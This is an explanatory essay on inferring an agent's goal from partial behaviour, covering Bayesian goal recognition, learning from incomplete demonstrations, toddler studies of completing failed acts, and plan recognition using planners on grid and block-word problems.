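# Inferring an agent's goal from unfinished behaviour, and the safety of imitating incomplete demonstrations

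## What it means to infer a goal from unfinished behaviour

Goal recognition means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from an incomplete record of its actions. Both the agent and the observer may be a person, a robot or a computer program. For example, a shop assistant who sees a customer running a finger along a shelf may infer that the customer is looking for something and walk over to help. Engineers would like machines that work close to people to do the same. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) lists medical support, self-driving vehicles and social care as applications.

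Once an agent has reached its goal, there is usually little left to infer. The problem is more interesting when an observer has to judge earlier, while the agent's actions still fit several goals, and may have to act before the goal becomes clear.

An observer normally starts with a list of candidate goals. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Fraga Pereira, 2021) defines the task as inferring an agent's goal from a set of such hypotheses, given a model of the environment and a sequence of observations. If the list omits the true goal, the observer can still become confident in a wrong one.

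### Goals, plans and activities

In 1978, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson described "plan recognition" as taking in a sequence of actions, inferring the goal behind it and organising the actions into a plan. In *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial for the AI conference AAAI, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) count at least three problems that have since gone by that name and distinguish them by their inputs and outputs.

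Activity recognition takes noisy sensor readings and labels each stretch of time, as when a program divides football footage into passes and throw-ins. The main difficulty is the noise. Goal recognition takes cleaner input, a sequence of discrete actions such as a computer user's commands, and infers a goal, sometimes with a probability. This is difficult because one action can be evidence for several goals. Plan recognition takes the same kind of sequence but must produce a structure containing the tasks the agent has finished, the tasks still to come and, usually, the goal they serve. In the tutorial's example, someone defending a computer network against an intruder wants to know how far the attack has progressed as well as its goal.

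*A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2019) distinguishes activity recognition, which identifies what an agent is doing at the moment, from plan recognition, which identifies what it is doing overall, and goal recognition, which identifies why. As Masters and Vered point out, identifying the plan also identifies the goal, but in path-planning, identifying the goal may not identify the plan, since many routes lead to one destination. Knowing a colleague's goal can be enough to fetch what they will need, but keeping out of their way requires knowing their route.

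Freedman and Zilberstein call the "why" question "intent recognition", a term the AAAI slides advise against: "Don't use this term. Nothing good comes from it." The objection, which the slides label a digression of Geib's, is that readers take "intent" to mean different things. Some philosophers mean a commitment to carrying out a plan. Others mean a belief that certain actions will bring about a desired state, together with a belief that one will perform them. Soldiers mean what the senior officer wanted to happen. The advice has not caught on, and the tutorial itself has "Intent" in its title. A footnote in *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) still lists "plan recognition" and "intention recognition" as common alternatives to "goal recognition". "Goal recognition" is the safest of the three, because a goal can be defined exactly in a formal model, as a state of the world that the agent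 is trying to bring about.

### What the observer misses

"Partial observation" covers several different defects, and they call for different treatment.

In the simplest case, the agent has not finished, so the observer has a prefix, which is the agent's course of action up to the moment of judgement. A record can also have gaps in the middle. Freedman and Zilberstein give three reasons for this: the observer blinks, the sensors cannot detect a certain kind of action, or a transcript mentions only the key moments. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) covers both cases with one definition, in which the observer receives an accurate, ordered subset of the actions that the agent performed.

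That is convenient for running experiments, but it hides whether an action the observer didn't see never happened or was simply missed. Suppose an observer did not see a colleague pick up her coat. If the observer watched her without a break, this is evidence that she is not going out. If the observer looked away for a minute, it is hardly evidence at all, and if the camera never shows the coat rack, further watching will not help. Even an unbroken record of her behaviour so far leaves room for doubt, because she may still go back for the coat.

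Noise is another defect, in which the record contains something that did not happen. Masters and Vered found that researchers use the word for both false observations and real but suboptimal behaviour. They recommend keeping "noise" for false observations, since a system built to tolerate detours may be unable to handle a faulty sensor. They also distinguish missing observations from observations that each convey only part of the situation, which the phrase "partial observability" tends to blur.

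Even a perfect record of a prefix may not be enough to tell two goals apart. In 2014, Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed a measure of this called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the length of the longest prefix that optimal plans for two different goals share. An agent that behaves optimally can go that far without revealing which goal it is pursuing.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports an experiment on what people infer from such a prefix. Sixteen participants watched a film of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The film stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In two of the conditions, a solid wall forced the dot to take the same route towards A and B until after the tenth step. Participants gave A and B similar ratings until the dot had cleared the wall and turned, when their uncertainty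 disappeared. When the experimenters opened a gap in the wall but kept the dot's path the same, participants rated B significantly lower while the dot was still going round the wall, because a dot heading for B could have taken a shorter route through the gap. Since the dot moved identically in both versions, the difference in ratings came from the availability of a route it had not taken.

### What the observed person wants the observer to think

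Researchers usually sort goal recognition into three types, based on how the person being watched relates to the observer. In keyhole recognition, the person does not know that anyone is watching, or does not care. In intended recognition, the person knows and tries to make the goal clear. In adversarial recognition, the person tries to hide the goal or suggest a false one.

The same movement can mean different things, depending on whether the agent thinks she is being watched and what she wants an observer to believe. A wide swing to the left is a mild inefficiency if she thinks she is alone. If she wants to be understood, it may be a signal, and if she wants to mislead, it may be evidence that her goal is on the right. Deception can be systematic. Masters and Sardina (2017) studied how to choose a path that hides the true goal for as long as possible.

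Researchers usually assume keyhole recognition, often without saying so. Masters and Vered call an observer who always makes this assumption naïve, and in 2021 they knew of no work on deception based on goal recognition that used any other kind of observer. So the methods below are most trustworthy when the people being observed don't care what the observer concludes.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Most systems that attach probabilities to goals use Bayes' rule. Write G for a goal and O for the observed actions. Then

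$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to the goal before seeing any actions. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the agent has that goal. The denominator sums P(O | G)P(G) over all the candidate goals, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one. P(G | O) is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the observed actions.

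The prior can come from habit, statistics or a guess. The likelihood needs a theory of how people with goals behave. Early systems took it from a library of known plans. The usual replacement is an assumption of noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people take cheaper courses of action more often than costlier ones, but not always. In symbols,

$$P(\text{plan} \mid G) \propto e^{-\beta \times \text{cost}(\text{plan})}$$

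Cost can be distance, time, effort or anything else the person would rather spend less of. The parameter β sets how strongly cost affects the person's choice. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the lowest-cost plan approaches 1. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) applies the rule to a partial record by finding the lowest cost of reaching the goal with a plan that includes the observed actions. It then compares this with the lowest cost of reaching the same goal with a plan that does not include them, so a goal is not judged less likely just because it is far away.

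*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential curve above. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by a certain amount on average. The distribution that fits this fact and assumes nothing further (the one with maximum entropy) is that exponential, and each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β.

### A worked example

A colleague gets up from her desk and heads for either the exit or the printer. At each junction in the corridor, left is the shorter way to the exit and right is the shorter way to the printer, by the same amount. Suppose β is such that she takes the shorter way to her goal two times out of three. A left turn is then twice as likely if she is heading for the exit as if she is heading for the printer, so each left turn doubles the odds that she is heading for the exit.

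She turns left three times. The table shows how likely two observers think it is that she is leaving. One began with even odds, and the other knew that people leave only one time in ten at this hour. The last two columns repeat the calculation for observers who overestimate her consistency and set β twice as high, so each left turn counts fourfold.

| Left turns seen | Prior 50%, true β | Prior 10%, true β | Prior 50%, β doubled | Prior 10%, β doubled |
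|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 80% | 31% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% | 94% | 64% |
| 3 | 89% | 47% | 98% | 88% |

With the correct β, the two observers started 40 points apart and are 42 points apart after three turns. Both have watched the same walk and reasoned correctly, but one is nearly sure that she is leaving while the other still thinks the printer slightly more likely, because early inferences depend largely on the prior. More evidence would bring the two together slowly. The first observer passes 90% at the fourth left turn and the second at the seventh, by which time she may already have left.

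Equal priors are therefore a less neutral assumption than they seem. Masters and Vered note that researchers often adopt them "without loss of generality" and leave it unclear whether their method would work with other priors. The choice of priors strongly affects the inferred goal when only a short prefix has been observed, but hardly matters when the record is long.

An observer can also be too sure because it assumes too high a β. In the right-hand columns, doubling β takes the sceptical observer from 47% to 88% on the same three turns. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds, by theory and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful when a machine infers what people want, and that estimating β from the person's behaviour helps. Yet according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice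 is to fix a single value for all feedback, regardless of its reliability.

The example also treats each turn as separate evidence. If a wet floor on the right explains all three left turns, they count as one piece of evidence, and the observer should be much less confident in the inferred goal.

### Where noisy rationality fits badly

A single β has to account for everything the model leaves out. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. If the model allows her only one fixed goal, it can explain her behaviour only with a low β, which means treating her as erratic. But she may have changed her mind, or posted a letter and gone on to her next errand. In the maze experiment, the version of the model that let goals change partway best predicted people's judgements.

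*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises further objections to the model, pointing to other plausible models of noisy choice and arguing that people act on reasons that no single scale of preference captures. Human observers also do not seem to rely on efficiency alone. Berkovitz and Parush had 30 people watch a robot arm move towards one of two objects, along paths from straight to strongly curved, and name the target as fast as they could. People were quickest on the paths that stayed farthest from the other object, even though for one of the targets that path was about as inefficient as the design allowed. For the other target, it was the straight path. When *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) ran rationality-based algorithms on a simulation of the task, none reproduced the human pattern. Its explanation, that participants had learned during the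 experiment which curves to expect, is a conjecture.

### Learning from demonstrations

Some observers watch to learn to do the task themselves. Imitation learning trains a machine to act as a demonstrator does. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses pairs of situations and actions from the demonstrations to train the machine to predict the action from the situation. This procedure does not represent the purpose of the action.

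Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the demonstrator's goal by inferring a reward, a numerical score for outcomes that the behaviour appears to serve. The machine then plans for itself how to obtain that reward. This is goal recognition with an open-ended set of candidates, which increases the ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, is consistent with any behaviour. Weaknesses in the model of the demonstrator also affect the inferred reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if noisy rationality cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it cannot yield the right reward from behaviour alone.

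Both methods work less well when a demonstration is incomplete, which can happen in four ways. For example, a robot might learn to load a dishwasher by watching someone.

- The demonstration stops early. The phone rings and the demonstrator leaves with the rack half full.
- It fails. A plate slips and breaks.
- It has missing steps. The demonstrator's back hides the moment when the detergent goes in.
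- It never shows some relevant situation. In every session the glasses were whole, so the robot has seen nothing to tell it what to do with a cracked one.

A clone that fits the data may learn to stop at half a load, drop plates and skip the detergent, and what it does with the cracked glass will depend on how it happens to generalise from its training. A machine that infers the purpose could in principle finish the load without dropping plates. But it would be acting on a purpose that nobody had shown it in full, and if it guessed wrong, it might do something very different from what the demonstrator wanted.

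### When to act

In all these cases, an observer must decide whether to act on an inference that nothing has yet confirmed. With a posterior of 80%, a building's control system could sensibly call the lift for the colleague in the corridor, but should not shut down her computer. The decision depends not only on the posterior but also on how much harm a mistake would do, whether she would have time to correct it, and how much the system is likely to learn from her next few steps.

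The inference also depends on whether the observer can do more than wait. An observer watching someone in a corridor could walk to the corner for a better view, or ask her where she is going. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) criticises earlier research for assuming an observer who cannot act to improve the inference. This criticism is a little too broad, since Shvo and McIlraith published on active goal recognition in 2020, but it does describe the usual set-up.

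## Toddlers who complete an adult's failed attempt

A child who watches an adult hang a loop on a hook, and then hangs it up herself, may be copying the adult's movement or carrying out the adult's purpose. Her behaviour looks the same either way, but an observer can tell the difference when the adult fails. If the adult drops the loop just short of the hook, a child who copies the movement will drop it too, but a child who has understood the purpose will hang it up, although she has never seen anyone do so.

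In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) used this difference to test children too young to answer questions. Earlier evidence that three-year-olds explain people's behaviour by what those people want came mostly from what the children said.

### Five objects and four groups

Forty 18-month-olds took part, each sitting on a parent's lap across a table from the experimenter. Meltzoff had the five test objects specially built, so that no child could have played with them before.

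| Object | Intended act | How the adult failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell made of two tightly fitting halves | Pull it apart | One hand slipped off the end |
| Box with a recessed button, and a stick | Press the button with the stick, which sounds a buzzer | The stick came down beside the button |
| Nylon loop and horizontal prong | Hang the loop on the prong | The loop fell beside or below the prong |
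| String of beads and a cylinder | Lower the beads into the cylinder | The beads fell outside |
| Plastic square with a hole, and an upright peg | Fit the square over the peg | The hole missed the peg |

Meltzoff randomly assigned ten children to each of four groups. One group saw an adult succeed and another saw the adult fail. A third saw the adult handle the objects for the same length of time without succeeding or appearing to try, for example by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. The fourth saw no demonstration, to measure how often children would do the acts without being shown.

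The adult repeated each demonstration three times in about 20 seconds. The child then had 20 seconds with the object, counted from her first touch. The adult never described the task or showed, in his words or his face, that anything had gone wrong. He missed in a different way each time. The stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high, so a child who continued the pattern would have had no reason to hit the button next.

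| What the children saw | Average number of intended acts, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 3.8 |
| The adult failing | 4.0 |
| The adult handling the objects | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

The children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the acts performed, and both groups did far better than the other two. Those who had seen only failures took 5.1 seconds on average, not significantly longer than the 4.0 seconds taken by those who had seen the acts performed. Meltzoff searched the videotapes for signs that they were reaching the answer by trial and error and found none, though children's hands sometimes slipped off the dumbbell and they then pulled harder.

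It is also unlikely that the children completed the acts because they were unable to copy anything else. In the group that saw the adult merely handle the objects, nine out of ten children copied at least one of his arbitrary movements, compared with two of the thirty children in the other groups. Toddlers will copy a pointless movement, but when the adult appeared to be trying and failing to do something, these toddlers usually completed the act.

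### A machine that slips

Seeing something slide off the end of a dumbbell might suggest pulling it apart, whether a person or a machine is doing it. To check, Meltzoff tested another sixty 18-month-olds using only the dumbbell. Half watched a woman try to pull it apart and fail. The other half watched two mechanical arms, operated by a hidden experimenter, grip the dumbbell with pincers and make the same movements. When a pincer slid off the end, its two prongs sprang together as the woman's fingers did.

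Children in both groups watched almost continuously, and none fussed or turned to their parents. Yet 60% of those who had seen the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had seen the machine. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate things, in terms of goals and intentions.

Meltzoff claimed only that the children had responded to more than the adult's physical movements. They may have attributed an intention to her, meaning a state of mind that caused her movements, or they may have seen only that the action had a goal, without considering her mind. The experiments could not distinguish these two readings. The weaker one is enough for goal recognition, since an observer can work out what an action is for without a theory of minds.

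The comparison lacks a useful control in which children see the machine succeed in pulling the dumbbell apart. If children seldom imitate machines, even successful ones, the low figure is weak evidence about whether they think machines have goals. Children may also attribute goals to some non-human agents. According to *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006), Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn obtained Meltzoff's result with 15-month-olds in their 2001 paper "Inferring the goals of a non-human agent".

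### What the objects themselves suggest

A loop can be hung on a hook, and psychologists call such a possible use an affordance. In Meltzoff's control groups, the objects alone seldom prompted the intended acts. But a failed attempt draws a child's attention to the parts that matter and brings them close together. She might then see what can be done with the objects without considering what the adult wanted.

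In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) tested this possibility with copies of Meltzoff's objects. In their first experiment, forty 19-month-olds in London each saw one of four displays. In three, taken from Meltzoff, the adult succeeded, failed or merely handled the objects. In the fourth, which was new, the child saw the objects in their starting position and then the result, but a screen hid the act that produced it. For the box, the screen stayed in place and the child only heard the buzzer. These children saw no attempt, so if they reproduced the result, they had not needed to interpret the adult's movements. Psychologists call this kind of learning emulation.

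The second experiment, with forty 17-month-olds, replaced the handling display with a new one. The adult picked up the loop, held it still about a centimetre from the prong for ten seconds and put it back, and did the equivalent with the other objects. This brought the relevant parts close together without showing a success or an obvious failure.

Huang and colleagues also changed the scoring by counting first acts separately. Meltzoff had counted an intended act whenever it occurred within the 20 seconds, but toddlers do several things with a toy in that time and may discover its use by playing with it. Huang and colleagues reasoned that a child who has learned an act by watching should do it first.

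| What the children saw | Experiment 1: within 20 seconds | Experiment 1: first act | Experiment 2: within 20 seconds | Experiment 2: first act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| The adult failing | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Start and result, with the act hidden | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% | 28% |
| The adult handling the objects | 25% | 12% | not tested | not tested |

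Over the full 20 seconds, the children who had seen failures did not differ significantly from those who had seen successes, as in Meltzoff's experiment. When only first acts were counted, the children who had seen failures produced the intended act much less often. In the first experiment, about two-fifths of their intended acts came after they had done something else with the object, compared with about a fifth for children who had seen successes. Seeing an adult fail did not help significantly more than seeing the result alone or the parts held together under either scoring rule.

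Huang and colleagues concluded that Meltzoff's result could be explained more simply if children were learning about the objects than if they were reading the adult's intentions. They did not claim that toddlers never read intentions in everyday life.

The objection is a good one, but the data support it less firmly than the table might suggest. With ten children in a group, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. For first acts in the first experiment, even the difference between 32% after a failure and 12% after mere handling was not significant. The children who saw the result also had information that the children who saw failures lacked. Their success shows that knowing the outcome is enough to produce the act, but does not explain how the other children worked out an outcome they had never seen. An adult who holds a loop just in front of a hook for ten seconds may also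 look very much like someone who means to hang it up.

A child's first act with the object is also an imperfect test of whether she understood the adult's goal. A child who has seen only failed attempts might know exactly what the adult wanted but still need to handle the object before she could do it, while one who has seen the act succeed already knows a movement that works.

When objects have one obvious use, a completed act is weak evidence that the child inferred the adult's goal, and the same would apply to a machine trained on failed demonstrations. A better test would use objects with two equally obvious uses, and have the adult fail at one in front of some children and at the other in front of the rest. If each group completed the act it had seen attempted, the objects alone could not explain the difference, though the experimenters would still have to make sure that the two failures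 did not simply bring different parts together.

### Objects that move without a person

Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*, tried to separate the person from the objects by editing video. They filmed the successful acts, then removed either the demonstrator's torso and hands or the moving part of the object. Seventeen-month-olds who saw the objects apparently moving by themselves produced the intended acts as often as those who saw the unedited film. Those who saw only the body movements did much worse. In a further experiment, a video that emphasised how the objects moved during failed attempts worked about as well as the one showing how they moved during successful ones.

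An explanation based on how the objects move seems to conflict with Meltzoff's finding that a machine's movements were of little use to children. But he tested the machine only with the dumbbell. When a hand slips off the dumbbell, the two halves stay together, so the object's movement doesn't show that it comes apart. A failed attempt with the loop or the beads, by contrast, moves one part most of the way to the other. The explanation therefore fits the dumbbell less well than the four objects Meltzoff left out of his machine test. The dumbbell result is still the best evidence in his paper that children were responding to the person, though it is limited by the missing control.

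Researchers on both sides agree that 18-month-olds often complete failed attempts. Huang and Charman describe the result as well replicated and cite four studies, including the London experiments. Children completed 80% of the failed acts in Meltzoff's experiment but 54% and 44% in the London ones, perhaps partly because Huang and colleagues put near misses into separate categories. Watching on video may also affect the rate. *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation* (Bellagamba, Laghi and colleagues, 2012) found that 18- and 24-month-olds seldom completed failed attempts they had watched on a screen. The children who did better tended to share more attention with the experimenter while watching.

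### Younger and older children

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) repeated the procedure with two age groups in *Re-enacting intended acts*. Their 18-month-olds behaved like Meltzoff's, but their 12-month-olds seldom completed the failed acts. At both ages, children reproduced an act more often after seeing all of it than after seeing only its result.

To complete an adult's failed attempt, a child needs more than an understanding of the adult's goal. As Schwier and colleagues point out, she also has to imagine a result she has never seen and then produce it herself. Results from this task therefore don't establish that children begin to understand goals between 12 and 18 months, and less demanding tests give different results. Brandone and Wellman used a habituation test, in which experimenters show infants one event until they lose interest and then see which changes make them look longer.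 Infants of 10 and 12 months treated a failed reach as directed at a goal.

Nielsen (2009), in *12-Month-Olds Produce Others' Intended but Unfulfilled Acts*, instead made the original task easier by giving 44 infants new objects whose possible outcome was easier to identify. The 12-month-olds completed failed acts as often as infants who had seen the acts succeed. This suggests that infants this age had failed earlier because they had difficulty picturing the outcome. The result also lends some support to Huang and colleagues, because an object whose outcome is easy to identify has a strong affordance.

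Their follow-up, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2006), *Preschoolers' behavioural reenactment of "failed attempts"*, tested older children, aged 31 and 41 months. Other experiments had already shown that children of about this age can read intentions. Yet both groups produced fewer intended acts at first touch after seeing a failure than after seeing a success, and no more than children who had seen only the result. Huang and colleagues took this as further evidence that children learn from the objects. But it also weakens their earlier argument, which treated the same shortfall in toddlers as evidence that they were not reading intentions.

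After watching a failed attempt, the 41-month-olds copied the failure itself on 34% of trials, compared with 10% for the 31-month-olds. Children therefore don't simply outgrow copying movements once they can complete an intended act.

Even 12-month-olds vary how closely they copy. Schwier and colleagues had an adult make a toy dog enter a house by jumping down the chimney. When the door had been open during the demonstration, 13 of 16 infants used the chimney at least once in two trials. When the door had been locked, only 7 of 16 did, although it was always open on the infants' turns. The difference appeared mainly on the second trial. Like the adults in Baker and colleagues' maze experiment, the infants seem to have interpreted the route according to whether an easier one had been available.

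## A walker on a grid: recognising goals with a planner

The toddlers who completed a failed act had to infer a result nobody had shown them. Early plan-recognition programs could not do this, because they chose among plans their designers had written in advance.

The subject began partly as psychology. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented a system called BELIEVER as a theory of how people understand the actions of others. The theory was limited to one actor at a time. *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) then put the problem into formal logic, and much of the later work started from that version.

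### Plan libraries

A plan library lists the known ways of achieving known goals. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) illustrates the idea with four plans.

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun, go to the bank |
| Cash a cheque | Go to the bank |

Suppose an observer learns that a man has obtained a gun. The library lists what each plan requires, but that is not enough to deduce what he is doing. Kautz therefore also assumes that the library is complete, so every action belongs to some plan in it. The man must then be either hunting or robbing a bank, since those are the only plans in the library that require getting a gun.

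If he next goes to the bank, he may be robbing it, or he may be cashing a cheque on his way to hunt. Under Kautz's theory, the best explanation is the one with the fewest separate plans, so the observer concludes that he is robbing the bank. If the observer knows that there is no robbery, the observer concludes instead that he is cashing a cheque and going hunting.

Counting plans ignores how common each one is. If a thousand hunters stop at the bank for every armed robber, robbery is almost certainly the wrong conclusion. Kautz granted that a probabilistic approach handles this better, because it can treat some plans as more likely than others from the start. Charniak and Goldman took that approach in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991) and developed it in a 1993 journal article. Their model uses facts about the world to build a Bayesian network, which is a graph of possible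 plans and actions with probabilities on its links. It then finds the plans that the observed actions make most probable.

Adding probabilities to a library doesn't help with a plan that is missing from it, because the missing plan in effect gets a probability of zero. If the man got the gun to hand it in at a police station, no entry in the table matches, and the assumption that the table is complete still forces the conclusion that he is hunting or robbing a bank.

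Kautz accepted this limit and recommended the approach for stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list every way of achieving a goal. In many settings, such a list is impossible to write. On a grid where a walker moves only up, down, left or right, there are 3,003 shortest routes to a place ten cells up and five across, not counting longer ones. Vered (2018) points out in *Mirroring* that a plan library fails on an unfamiliar plan even when the plan leads to a familiar goal, and that whoever adds a goal must also add the plans for reaching it.

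### Generating plans instead of storing them

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a description of the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The description lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. In the simplest setting, called classical planning, actions always have their expected effects and the starting situation is fully known.

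*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the library with a planner. The method keeps a candidate goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. In one example, someone is stacking six lettered blocks into a tower that will spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions from the starting arrangement. When the plan must include the actions already seen, TRAY still takes 14 but the other two take more, so only TRAY remains.

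This test assumes that the agent never wastes a step, so a single detour can rule out the true goal, and sometimes every goal. The following year, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the test with a probability, using the comparison of costs described earlier. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions in order and the lowest-cost plan that does not. The first plan's cost minus the second's is the extra cost of behaving as observed. A formula based on noisy rationality converts this difference into a likelihood for Bayes' rule.

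Ordinary planners cannot take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner rewrite the planning problem. They add a marker for each observed action. The action switches its marker on only if the marker for the previous observed action is already on, so the last marker is on only if the whole observed sequence has occurred. The first plan must reach the goal with the last marker on, and the second must reach it with the last marker off. Any standard planner can solve both problems.

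Write c(G, O) for the cost of the first plan and c(G, ¬O) for the cost of the second. Then

$$\Delta = c(G, O) - c(G, \neg O), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}$$

If the two plans have the same cost, Δ is zero and the likelihood is one half. If the observed behaviour is a detour on the way to G, Δ is positive and the likelihood is below one half. If avoiding the observed actions would require a detour, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half.

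### The Noisy Walk

Ramírez and Geffner demonstrate the method on a grid of 11 by 11 cells. A walker starts in the middle of the bottom row and heads for one of six goals, labelled A to F. A horizontal or vertical move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. The walker reaches E by a route that doesn't fit a shortest route to any of the six goals, so the 2009 method would have ruled them all out.

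The shortest path to A that includes the first six moves has seven straight moves and three diagonal ones. A path without those six moves would need only one straight move and five diagonal ones. The table compares A with C for β = 1.

| | Goal A | Goal C |
|---|---|---|
| Cost difference Δ | (7 + 3√2) − (1 + 5√2) = 6 − 2√2 ≈ 3.17 | 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.83 |
| Likelihood of the observed moves | 1 / (1 + e^3.17) ≈ 0.04 | 1 / (1 + e^0.83) ≈ 0.30 |

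With equal priors, C is about 7.5 times as probable as A. Halving β reduces this ratio to about 2.3, and doubling β raises it to about 90.

The most probable goals change during the walk. They are A, B and C up to the third move, and C and D after the seventh. E becomes the clear favourite only after the eleventh. An observer who acted on the leading hypothesis at the seventh move would have gone to the wrong place. The calculation was still correct, because up to then the walker had behaved more like someone going to C or D.

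Both likelihoods in the table are below one half, so according to the formula, the walker was more likely to do something else under either goal. The observer loses this information when scaling the posteriors to add up to one. Six goals with likelihoods of 0.04 produce the same posteriors as six goals with likelihoods of 0.5. The unscaled figures are worth keeping because low values for every candidate suggest that the walker is wandering or going somewhere that isn't on the list. Most methods don't allow for an unlisted goal. Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues note in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* that researchers usually assume the true goal is among the candidates.

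The likelihoods also depend on the observer and the walker agreeing about costs. If the walker habitually goes through the park, the planner will treat each visit to the park as a detour and lower the probability of the true goal.

### Block Words

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on larger problems from six domains. Block Words was the hardest domain for the faster planners. In it, an agent arranges six lettered blocks into a tower that spells one of 20 words. They computed an optimal plan for a hidden word, showed the recogniser a sample of the plan's actions, and recorded which words it rated most probable. Each row of the table averages 15 problems. "Exact" refers to a planner that always finds an optimal plan, and "quick" to one that stops at the first plan it finds.

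| Share of actions seen | Words tied as most probable, exact planner | True word among them, exact planner | True word among the most probable, quick planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 3.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.23 | 100% | 54% |
| 70% | 1.27 | 100% | 73% |
| 100% | 1.13 | 100% | 73% |

With the exact planner, the true word was always among the favourites, and the number of favourites fell quickly as more actions became available. But this planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem on the computers of the time. The quick planner took under a minute but was much less reliable. Even with every action available, its favourites excluded the true word in about a quarter of the problems, and it produced little more than one favourite on average. If a planner finds a poor plan for one goal and a good plan for another, it can rank the goals in the wrong order,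 and the resulting probabilities don't reveal the error. A planner that kept improving its plans for up to four minutes per problem matched the exact results except when only 10% of the actions were available.

The percentages in the table refer to actions sampled from the whole plan, so the table does not measure early recognition. Six words were still possible with a 10% sample and about two with a 50% sample, but either sample can include actions from late in the plan. The plans were about ten to twelve actions long, so a 10% sample is roughly one action, and it is as likely to be the last as the first. If an observer sees five randomly chosen actions from a plan of ten, the latest of them is, on average, about the ninth.

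A prefix with the same number of actions would probably leave more words possible, because the first few actions often just move blocks out of the way, which could be a step towards many words. An action near the end places a letter where only some words have it. Recognition from scattered actions is useful for tasks such as reconstructing an intrusion from incomplete logs, but someone who must help or intervene before the plan is finished needs results for prefixes.

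### Why the true goal need not rank first

In four of the other five domains, even the exact planner sometimes left the true goal out of the goals it ranked highest when it was given only 10% of the actions. In a grid puzzle involving keys and locked rooms, this happened in a quarter of the problems. The agent was acting efficiently in these cases, because the hidden plan was an optimal plan for the true goal.

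Ramírez and Geffner explain how this can happen using a simpler grid without diagonal moves. Masters and Sardina's *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* gives exact measurements for the grid. Goal M is ten cells directly above the start. Goals L and R are at the same height as M, five cells to its left and right. The walker's first move is up.

That move lies on a shortest route to each of the three goals. But a walker going to L could have started left, and one going to R could have started right, without taking a longer route. A walker going to M who doesn't go straight up has to step aside and come back, which takes 12 moves instead of 10. The length of the shortest route with the observed move, minus the length of the shortest route without it, is therefore −2 for M and 0 for L and R. With β at 1 and equal priors, the posterior is 47% for M and 27% each for L and R.

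If the walker is going to L, her true goal ranks below M after the first step, even though that step was perfectly efficient. The ranking is still reasonable, because people going to M are more likely to start this way. Once she turns left, the difference for M and R rises to 2 while L stays at 0, and L becomes the most probable goal at 68%.

It is unclear how large M's early lead should be. Masters and Sardina reproduced the layout and obtained probabilities of 34.2% for M and 32.9% for each of the other goals, as one would expect from a much lower β. They also argue that the reasoning behind the lead doesn't carry over to other cases. If M should gain because only one optimal route leads there, a goal with two optimal routes should have an advantage over a goal with thousands, but the formula gives it none.

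In their example, an obstacle leaves only two shortest routes to L, one beginning with a walk straight up and the other with a walk to the left, while R still has 3,003. If the walker has gone straight up for five cells, that fits half of the shortest routes to L but only 252 of those to R, or about 8%. If people choose evenly among the shortest routes, this observation is about six times as likely when the goal is L as when it is R. Yet Δ is zero for both goals, because each has at least one shortest route that fits the observation and at least one that does not, so the method rates them as equally probable.

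Ramírez and Geffner were open about the approximation that causes this. Strictly, the likelihood of an observation is a sum over all the plans that contain it,

$$P(O \mid G) = \sum_{\pi \text{ containing } O} P(\pi \mid G)$$

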